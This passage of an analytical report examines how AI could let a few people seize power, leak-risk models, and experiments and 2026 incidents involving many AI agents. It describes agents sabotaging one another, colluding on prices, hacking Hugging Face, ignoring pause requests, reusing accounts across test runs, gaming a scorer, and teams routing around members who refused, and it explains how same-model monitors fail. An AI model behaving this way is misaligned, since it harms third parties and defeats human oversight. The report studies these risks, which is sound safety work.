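2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do those people's work.
3. A few people could determine whom the AI systems obey.
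4. A few people could therefore seize a country and keep it, even if almost everyone else objected.

### Helping and not resisting

Some evidence that coups need cooperation comes from coups that failed. In Ghana, by Davidson's account, soldiers who had taken power gave it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society disliked their rule and stopped cooperating. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president planning a coup could expect little help from them. Military coups are very rare in established democracies. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela.

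But the number of people who must actively help can be small. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Suppose that defending the government is worth 2 to a commander if the government survives and −10 if it falls, while staying in barracks is worth 0 either way. If *q* is the chance that the coup succeeds, defending the government is worthwhile only when

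2(1 − *q*) > 10*q*,

so *q* must be below one sixth. Once every commander sees a 20% chance of success, they all stay in barracks and the coup succeeds, even if they all hate the plotters. This is why plotters capture radio stations. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

A tenth of an army can therefore be enough for a takeover. Large numbers protect a country only when people expect one another to resist. The first step of the argument is true only if "cooperation" includes doing nothing. The Ghanaian case suggests that the wider public matters most after the takeover, when the new rulers need people to keep the country running.

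### What AI would change

Davidson's claims about AI are forecasts, and the evidence for them is thinner. He expects that a leader could use AI systems that follow instructions "with far fewer qualms" to replace officials who have ethical limits. The clearest case is a robot that can fully replace a soldier. Davidson thinks current law might allow a government to program such robots to obey only the head of state. A leader's group might also keep the most capable AI from its opponents and use it to outmanoeuvre them.

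The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if the AI systems had loyalties as varied as people's. Davidson replied that having 10% of them secretly loyal to the plotters would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. If he is right, AI systems that merely refuse illegal orders only partly replace soldiers who might resist. But armed AI systems that decide for themselves when to resist a government would be dangerous too.

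A stronger objection is that automation makes the plotters depend on new people. Engineers have to train the systems, testers have to miss or conceal a hidden loyalty, and somebody has to supply electricity and spare parts. The argument therefore depends on whether these people answer to the plotters. The plotters would also have to trust the AI, since few human staff would be left to notice if it pursued goals of its own. This risk is a good reason not to attempt such a coup, but it won't deter an overconfident leader.

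The argument gives good reason to think automation could remove an old safeguard, but it is much less informative about how soon this could happen or how likely anyone is to try.

### The chance that someone talks

A plan can also fail because someone exposes it. If each of *n* people independently exposes it with probability *k*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing a plot, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63% for 1,000 people and 2% for 20. If AI systems that keep secrets replace 980 of the 1,000, the plotters are therefore far less likely to be exposed, even though the remaining people are no more loyal than before.

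The formula assumes that each person's chance of talking is independent of whether the others talk. Fear breaks this assumption because it can silence everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that a purge has frightened the whole group into silence, and that otherwise each person talks with probability 0.2%. Each person's overall chance of talking is still 0.1%. The chance of exposure stays at 2% for 20 people but falls to 43% for 1,000, and adding more people could never raise it above 50%.

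Plotters recruit the people they trust most first, so the next 980 recruits are more likely to talk than the first 20, and automation may remove the riskiest participants. Dividing the work into compartments reduces *n*. If only 50 of the 1,000 people know what their work is for, the chance of exposure is about 5%. Shared information raises that chance, since a single memo can alert all 1,000 at once, and one person who speaks out may encourage others.

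### Estimates from real secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used three secrets that came out to estimate how often insiders talk. Under PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The third secret was the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

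| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance that one person exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With *p* as this yearly chance, *N* as the number of people and *t* as the number of years, his formula for the chance of exposure is

1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

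Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that a group can have at most 2,531 members if it wants to keep the risk of exposure below 5% over five years, 502 over 25 years and 125 over a century. If NASA had faked the Moon landings and all 411,000 people it employed at its peak had known, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out in under four years.

The paper contained a mathematical error. In some of its graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out went down as the conspirators died, which is impossible. After readers complained in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size. The figures above are for groups of constant size, so the correction doesn't affect them.

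The formula still gives odd results for very large groups. The expression in square brackets can't exceed 1, so even with a billion conspirators, the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. Applying the simpler formula to each person in each year would cut that time for a Moon-landing hoax from 3.7 years to 1.8. The limit makes large conspiracies look safer than they are, so it doesn't weaken Grimes's case against them.

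The choice of data is a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes had used only secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many secrets have been kept, so the true leak rates could be much lower. Hagen also objected that Grimes had counted everyone in an institution as knowing its secret, although most NSA employees knew nothing about PRISM. He thought only a few hundred people might have needed to know about a faked Moon landing.

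Hagen's point about numbers can support either side. If 400 people had known about a faked landing, Grimes's lowest rate would give only an 8% chance of exposure in 50 years. But if only 300 people had known about PRISM, the rate per person would be 100 times higher, and exposure of the faked landing would be almost certain even with 400 insiders. The result depends on whether the share of staff who know is similar in the two cases, which outsiders rarely know.

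Hagen also argued that Tuskegee refutes the model, because the deception began in 1932 and lasted 40 years. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it. Hagen is right that the men were deceived from the start, but counting from 1932 lowers the estimated rate only from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Even at the original rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so one such case can't refute the model.

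His most useful criticism is that a leak may achieve nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the NSA's access to customers' data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also gave warnings. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. If only one leak in ten persuades anybody, the chance of exposure when 1,000 people are involved falls from 63% to about 10%.

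Leaks may therefore be a weak defence against a coup, which needs secrecy for months rather than decades. By Grimes's formula, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 0.4% chance of being exposed within a year at his lowest leak rate and about a 20% chance at his highest. People may be more willing to report a coup than bad forensic work, but refusal to take part is probably the more important safeguard.

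### When any one person can do harm

The same formula applies when any member of a group can do something harmful alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such harm can happen even if everyone wants what is best for all. Suppose publishing a discovery would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each scientist estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each scientist then has a 16% chance of thinking that publication would do good. If any of them can publish, the chance that someone does is about 50% with four scientists and 58% with five.

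Large groups can make even terrible mistakes likely. If the true value is −3, one scientist has only a 0.13% chance of misjudging it as positive, but among 1,000 scientists the chance that at least one does is 74%. Unlike Condorcet's majority vote, this arrangement lets the most optimistic person decide, and that person's error tends to grow with the size of the group. Vetoes create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic member can block something good.

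Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a higher expected benefit before acting, or accept the result of a vote. If the five scientists decide by majority vote, the chance of publishing falls from 58% to 3%.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, is a difficult case for this proposal because most of the officials with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the vote might have to include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember lone acts that turned out well than those that didn't. Their proposal also applies only to people acting for the common good. The other commanders' silence in the plotters' meeting is poor evidence that they approve, so a commander who objects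 has little reason to defer to it.

At an AI developer, the same employees may be able to expose a secret plan and leak the company's best AI model. Suppose 1,000 employees can do both, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan and a 0.1% chance of leaking the model. Each event then has a 63% chance of happening. Cutting the group to 20 people reduces each chance to 2%, so limiting access to prevent theft also leaves fewer people who could expose the plan. The company can avoid this by letting many employees see what its AI systems are for but allowing only a few to copy them.

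### Ten people in a reluctant company

A small group can also have influence without exposing or blocking anything. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* describes an imaginary developer in a hurry, where ten employees seriously worry that its AI could escape human control. The company talks about safety but doesn't take this risk seriously. Shlegeris thought the ten could still substantially reduce the danger by gathering evidence of it, doing research and adding safety measures. They have little political capital, so letting them work has to be easier for the company than firing them. Their measures must use few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work.

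Commenters under the essay doubted that such measures exist. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful change makes somebody's work harder, if only because the safety staff have to keep asking colleagues for information. The same commenter guessed that the ten would get 0.3% of the company's computing power, less than the 3% Shlegeris sometimes imagined. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might start with 1%, the commenter reasoned, but would get less because their work was less useful to the company. The commenter thought that even 0.3% was enough for useful research.

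The disagreement is mainly about how many other people must consent. Ten employees can write a study on their own, and outside researchers can help them by developing methods that are easy to adopt. But the employees can't delay a product unless someone with authority agrees. Shlegeris also thought that one more such employee matters less at Anthropic, where many others would try to do the same work. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to stay at a reluctant company than to join a careful one.

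A few committed people can also matter more than many indifferent ones if the company plans something seriously wrong. If ten people would each independently expose the plan with probability 20%, the chance of exposure is 89%, compared with 63% for 1,000 people at 0.1% each. But the company may keep information from the committed people or stop hiring people like them. It could also move its most important work to a small trusted group and use AI for the rest, so that the ten never learn of the plan.

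### Counting the people a plan needs

An analyst can work out whose consent a scenario needs by listing the acts it requires and asking who must perform each act, who could stop it and who would know its purpose. The same person may appear in all three groups. Anyone who could stop an act but lets it happen counts as consenting, even if they disapprove.

It also matters whether the plan needs everyone in a group or only enough of them, because refusal protects people only when those who refuse are hard to replace. Suppose ten officials each have an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order, independently of one another. If the plan needs all ten, the chance that they all obey is 11%. If AI can do the work of seven, only the other three must obey, and the chance rises to 51%. But if any three of the ten would have been enough, at least three would almost certainly have obeyed, even without AI.

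The table applies this to a hypothetical president who orders the cancellation of an election. The numbers are invented.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| People who carry out the order | 5,000 soldiers and officials | 40 operators |
| People who set up the AI systems | None | 60 engineers and testers |
| People who could stop it | Courts, legislators and other soldiers, if enough act together | The same people, if they can still resist; anyone who can shut down the AI systems |

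If everyone in the first two rows knows the purpose and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, automation cuts the chance of exposure from 99% to about 10%. If the president can change whom an existing system obeys without the engineers' help, only the 40 operators remain, and the chance falls to 4%. A rule that independent testers must approve any such change would raise the number of people who must go along.

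The AI systems might refuse as well, but if all 5,000 copies of one AI model respond to the order in the same way, they add only one separate chance of refusal, not 5,000.

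## Deployments made of many copies of one AI model

Copies of one AI model might all respond to an order in the same way because they have the same weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how an AI model responds to a given input. But each instance also has its own context, tools and task, and these can lead copies to behave quite differently. Much of the evidence dates from the summer of 2026. Anthropic published experiments on groups of its own AI models, and OpenAI and the British government both reported that AI agents had worked together during tests without permission. (An AI agent here is an instance that uses tools and works through many steps by itself.)

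### Alike without a common goal

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 instances started at the same moment to build a computer game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When instances could write short fiction on any subject, several instances across several runs titled their first piece "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each instance had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Instances with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have shared what they learned.

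This is correlated behaviour, which can look like unity when it is closer to the opposite. Anthropic also had instances play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their overall rewards. A single agent that controlled every player and wanted the highest total reward would have had them all cooperate.

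In another experiment, instances had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. Frequent requests are a good way to get a job through if no other instance is making them, but in one run the instances made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different histories and won't all be copies of Claude. That is probably right for a marketplace where many companies' agents meet. It applies less to a single company that sets a thousand instances of one AI model to work on the same code with the same instructions, since that would repeat the experiment's conditions.

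### A hundred instances with a 1% risk

Suppose a company runs 100 instances, and each has a 1% chance of failing badly. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance that all fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰. If their failures are perfectly correlated, either all fail or none do. The middle column of the table combines the two cases. There is a 0.5% chance that something all the instances encounter makes every one fail, and otherwise each fails independently with a probability of about 0.5%.

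| | Independent | Partly correlated | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all fail together | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |

Correlation between copies can lower or raise risk. Suppose each of 100 instances has a 1% chance of failing. If a single failure does all the damage, as when any instance could publish a password, perfect correlation cuts the risk from 63% to 1%. But if all 100 are checking the same release for danger, and only one needs to notice it, perfect correlation raises the risk from practically nothing to 1%. Correlation also makes voting less accurate, because the gain in accuracy that Condorcet found depends on voters making independent errors.

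Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. If an instance does something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and the monitor independently misses 1% of harmful actions, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor is a copy that misjudges exactly the same cases, one task in 100 does. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a monitor should always be a different AI model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family.

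Anyone who tests one instance at a time will measure a failure rate of 1% in all three columns. To tell them apart, a tester must run many instances in the same surroundings. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways many instances could fail at once. A harmful idea may spread between instances through messages, or all the instances may encounter the same thing in their environment, such as a file in a code base shared across a company. Neither requires any instance to have had a harmful goal beforehand, so evidence that an AI model has no stable hidden goal doesn't rule out a sudden failure of this kind. Anderson also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which spread through messages was easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

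### Rivals that coordinate

Copies with opposed interests can coordinate very well. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight instances sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to wholesale. With a private channel, the instances began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the sellers still used the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

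The silent price-matching has two possible explanations. Each seller may have watched the list and kept its price high because it expected the others to respond to any cut, which would be coordination. Or the sellers, having the same weights and the same costs, may have arrived at the same price independently. One could test this by raising the wholesale price for one seller and checking whether the others' prices change. Customers pay the same in both cases, but hiding the list would help only if the sellers were reacting to it.

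### A common goal and poor teamwork

Copies with the same goal may still work together badly. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 instances 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. Telling the instances which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

The AI models differed greatly in how they shared the work. In groups of 80, instances of Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and instances of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these reached the main version, often because they conflicted with one another. Instances of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only instances of Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

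Another experiment isolated information sharing. Groups of four instances chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, while individual instances had decisive facts that the others lacked. A single instance with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Over 400 trials for each model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%.

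These groups are teams in Marschak and Radner's sense, because their members share a goal but have different information. Sharing weights didn't help them, because the decisive facts were in their separate contexts. People in similar experiments also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A forecaster who modelled four copies as one agent with all their information would have mispredicted most decisions by every model except Mythos 5.

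Teamwork went better on a job that divides easily. Anthropic asked 45 instances to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, gave them a forum, and had another instance judge which findings were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Separate instances, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the parts assigned to the separate instances, and within those parts Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The group had built its own tools, specialised, and searched wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, so talking changed where the instances looked more than how efficiently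 they searched.

### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic gave three instances of the same AI model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none knew the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down one another's work, and planted malicious code disguised as another instance's. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing something similar in real use.

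The researchers ran this 120 times for each AI model, with each run lasting four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In successful runs, the instances recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Greater ability was not enough to produce this behaviour, and Mythos-class instances often locked the others out before making peace.

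Some groups of Mythos 5 instances agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version of the program ran best. In one group of three, the instance working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The rivals had adopted a decision procedure, but one of them had tried to shape it to its own advantage, as a committee chair might by choosing the order of the votes.

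In this experiment, the instances' goals came from their instructions, but their shared weights led them to pursue those goals in similar ways. This similarity may even have made the fighting worse, because each instance faced two equally stubborn opponents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic set up its groups deliberately, but OpenAI had meant the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to work alone, each on its own problem in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that couldn't solve their problems improvised a message board inside the company's systems and used it to work together.

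OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Magma scenario and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

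The agents shared notes, discoveries, login credentials, programs and requests for help, and they assigned one another work. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even in a very long run. This was partly because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked wrecking them, so that the others could learn from the result.

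One agent gave its notes to a new agent that it called an "exact duplicate", which had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent later directed hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also understood one another's cryptic messages surprisingly easily. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar AI models working on similar tasks.

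But the agents also chose individual names, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then took their silence as consent. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Goals spread through messages as well. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Mistakes spread too. Agents had concluded from a research paper about the test that a scoring program would check how they obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, yet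 they spent days attacking another company to learn about the check.

METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals made little difference because the attack needed only some of the agents, just as a coup may need only some of the soldiers.

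The evidence about how well the agents coordinated is weaker because it relies on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The three people studying the material used the model because there was far too much for them to read. METR warns that the AI analysts made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated.

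OpenAI's staff had trouble sharing information too. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that activity meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and let the tests resume.

### Contact between British test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a looser kind of cooperation in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven AI models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected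 the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI had intended each run as a separate trial, but because of this reuse, the ten runs are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how AI agents behave.

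Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and none in the other 34, although every run used the same weights. Differences between runs may explain part of this, since faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But AISI says that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

### How far the copies acted as one

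The best evidence for treating the OpenAI agents as one is that new instances built message boards again after staff erased the first. These instances started on 7 July and had built the new boards by the next day, and the agent that set up the main one didn't know that there had been any before. The unitary model is safe where replacing the individuals would not change the outcome, and here OpenAI had in effect replaced all of them. The tendency to seek out other agents came from the weights, probably as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, as OpenAI believes.

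A company can also stop every copy of a model at once, whereas dismissing one employee doesn't remove the others. OpenAI did this when it locked away the weights of the research model, which also prevented new copies. For decisions about training or withdrawing a model, its copies can therefore count as one agent.

The case for counting instances separately is stronger when the aim is to predict what a given instance will do. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and their tasks largely determined which ones did. OpenAI's AI models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Instructions mattered even more. OpenAI later found that giving an AI model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure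 during the same test. A forecast based only on the model's weights, without its context, could therefore be wrong by that factor.

It is harder to say whether the group on the board was itself an agent. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each member behave worse, or that the group may have been an agent in its own right, with worse goals than its members had. He also points out that agents seldom found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. By List's standard, the group was closer to being an agent than a crowd of strikers is, because it had assignments, vetoes and recognised owners for shared work. But its members followed these arrangements unevenly, and most of them lasted only a few days. Treating the group as one agent that wanted to trick the scoring program predicts the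 general direction of its behaviour well, but not the refusals, the quarrels or the overwritten files.

A takeover of the kind Cotra described would require copies to coordinate. In the attack, copies formed a common project without planning it in advance, so the need to coordinate is a weaker safeguard than it seemed. The project was modest, though. Greenblatt (2026), the third outside researcher, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Anderson expects future swarms to be more ambitious, because agents with larger goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others, but he concedes that the evidence from this incident is mixed.

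### Which unit is the agent?

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares philosophers' main answers to the question of what someone is talking to when they talk to an AI model. One answer is the model itself. David Chalmers rejects this because a model is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one character. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar conclusion using an approach close to Dennett's. They look for the unit whose behaviour is predicted well by a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, and they conclude that the model as a whole doesn't qualify.

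The hardware is a poor candidate too, because computers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive parts of one conversation, and a single chip may handle several conversations at once. This leaves what philosophers call the virtual instance, which is the AI model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. It is roughly what this report calls an instance. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches to a different AI model halfway through the conversation.

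Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation with an AI model. The model produces text one token at a time, and he argues that little connects one step to the next except the transcript and the unchanged weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on the results of internal processing at earlier steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels. If they are right, there is a principled reason to count instances separately, because information passes through a great many channels within an instance, while the agents in these experiments and incidents could exchange it only through messages, files and other traces. Much can be lost that way, as it was when the groups of four failed to pool their facts.

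Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, a character the AI model adopts, either within one conversation or across all the conversations where that character appears. In some experiments, training an AI model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code gave it a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. One change to the weights altered how all the copies tended to behave. This counts somewhat against the view that each conversation is a wholly separate individual.

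Some doubt that the question has to come first. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing the difference between an AI model and an instance. *Position* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that when an AI model answers a single question and keeps no memory, that exchange is the only evidence of an agent, and it is uncertain whether the same agent is there the next time.

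Lawyers may have to decide whether copies of a model are one agent or many. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The network turns out to have used a defence contractor's connection without permission, and they ask whether the copies are one agent or eighteen. To hold a person responsible, it is enough to trace each action to an owner. But if the law is to deter AI agents directly, a penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals it would frustrate, so they would count each coherent set of goals as one agent. By that standard, the three instances that fought over one program were three agents despite their identical weights, but they may have been one after a truce, so the number of agents can change within an afternoon.

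Arbel and colleagues propose making the units more stable by letting AI agents run a new kind of company that humans would own and that could hold property and be sued. The AI agents in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of money. This is Friedman's argument about competition applied to AI agents, and it has the same weakness. Competition offers little protection against a group that stays united until its first very large decision.

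## Teams of AI models with different roles

A company that puts several AI agents on one project often gives them different jobs, so that one plans the work, others do research or write code, and another checks the result. The company may have good evidence that the underlying AI model behaves well when it works alone, but that evidence covers the team only if good behaviour composes. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being wooden composes, because a stack of wooden chairs is also wooden, but being light enough to carry doesn't, because a stack of light chairs can be too heavy to carry.

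Developers mostly test the models in a team individually, not the team as a whole. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the reports that developers publish about the abilities and risks of new AI models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and some basic tests of groups for Claude Opus 5.

### A consultancy and a software team

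Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, using the same AI model for both. In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. Each of these ten tasks drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so each included a profitable way to do harm.

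The other two tasks went to a software team in which a project manager divided the work among coders. One was to build a program that recommends news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more readers. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

AI graders scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for adherence to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The researchers call the second measure an ethics score, though it measures only that adherence. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, averaged over the tasks. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned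 very high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from lending and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed finding these customers through low-income zip codes, steering them into refinancing every 18 months, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

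People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording alone did not raise a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still large. This check is limited because only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited for expertise in ethics.

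### How the constraint got lost

The transcripts suggest that much of the harm came from dividing up the work. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents told only to search the web or project revenue simply did those tasks. A single agent working on the whole problem nearly always discussed the ethics.

In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying that the program kept misinformation to a minimum. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, which gave each one a priority of

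0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence)

and put the highest first. False stories made up 88% of the program's top 50 recommendations, against 20% for a single agent's program. The instructions allowed 5%, so the single agent failed too, but by much less.

Teams also worked around members who objected. When some agents in the consultancy refused to help, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose a single agent refuses a harmful request 30% of the time, and a team has ten such agents that decide independently. If one refusal is enough to stop the work, the team stops 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the others can bypass anyone who refuses, the team stops only when all ten refuse, which happens about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). The two teams have the same members and differ only in their decision procedure.

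Reviewers didn't help much. One coder who had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, and didn't point out the conflict. More often, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work. Agents in the consultancy were also helpful to one another, and tended to add warnings to harmful proposals instead of rejecting them. Shen and colleagues conclude that simple review doesn't close the gap. Their transcripts support this for reviewers who see only one piece of the work, but a reviewer who saw the whole task and could stop it might do better.

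A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), supports that idea. It attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent respects the limits of its own job and no agent is responsible for the safety of the whole. Agents did better when they knew the safety goals of the whole system and had the authority to pursue them. Both conditions seem necessary. The objectors in the consultancy knew what was wrong but couldn't stop it, while the reviewers who had the power to stop the work weren't looking at it as a whole.

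### Newer models and other developers

The gap varies between AI models. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when working as an agent. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
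| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two rows, the newer AI model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams. On the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model can evidently carry over to a team, but a developer can't count on it for every task.

Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, as Opus 4.1 did. The results for the two OpenAI models are weak evidence either way. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left little room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. OpenAI also trained them on a different standard from Anthropic's constitution. When graded against OpenAI's published specification, single agents and teams differed in only some of the tasks.

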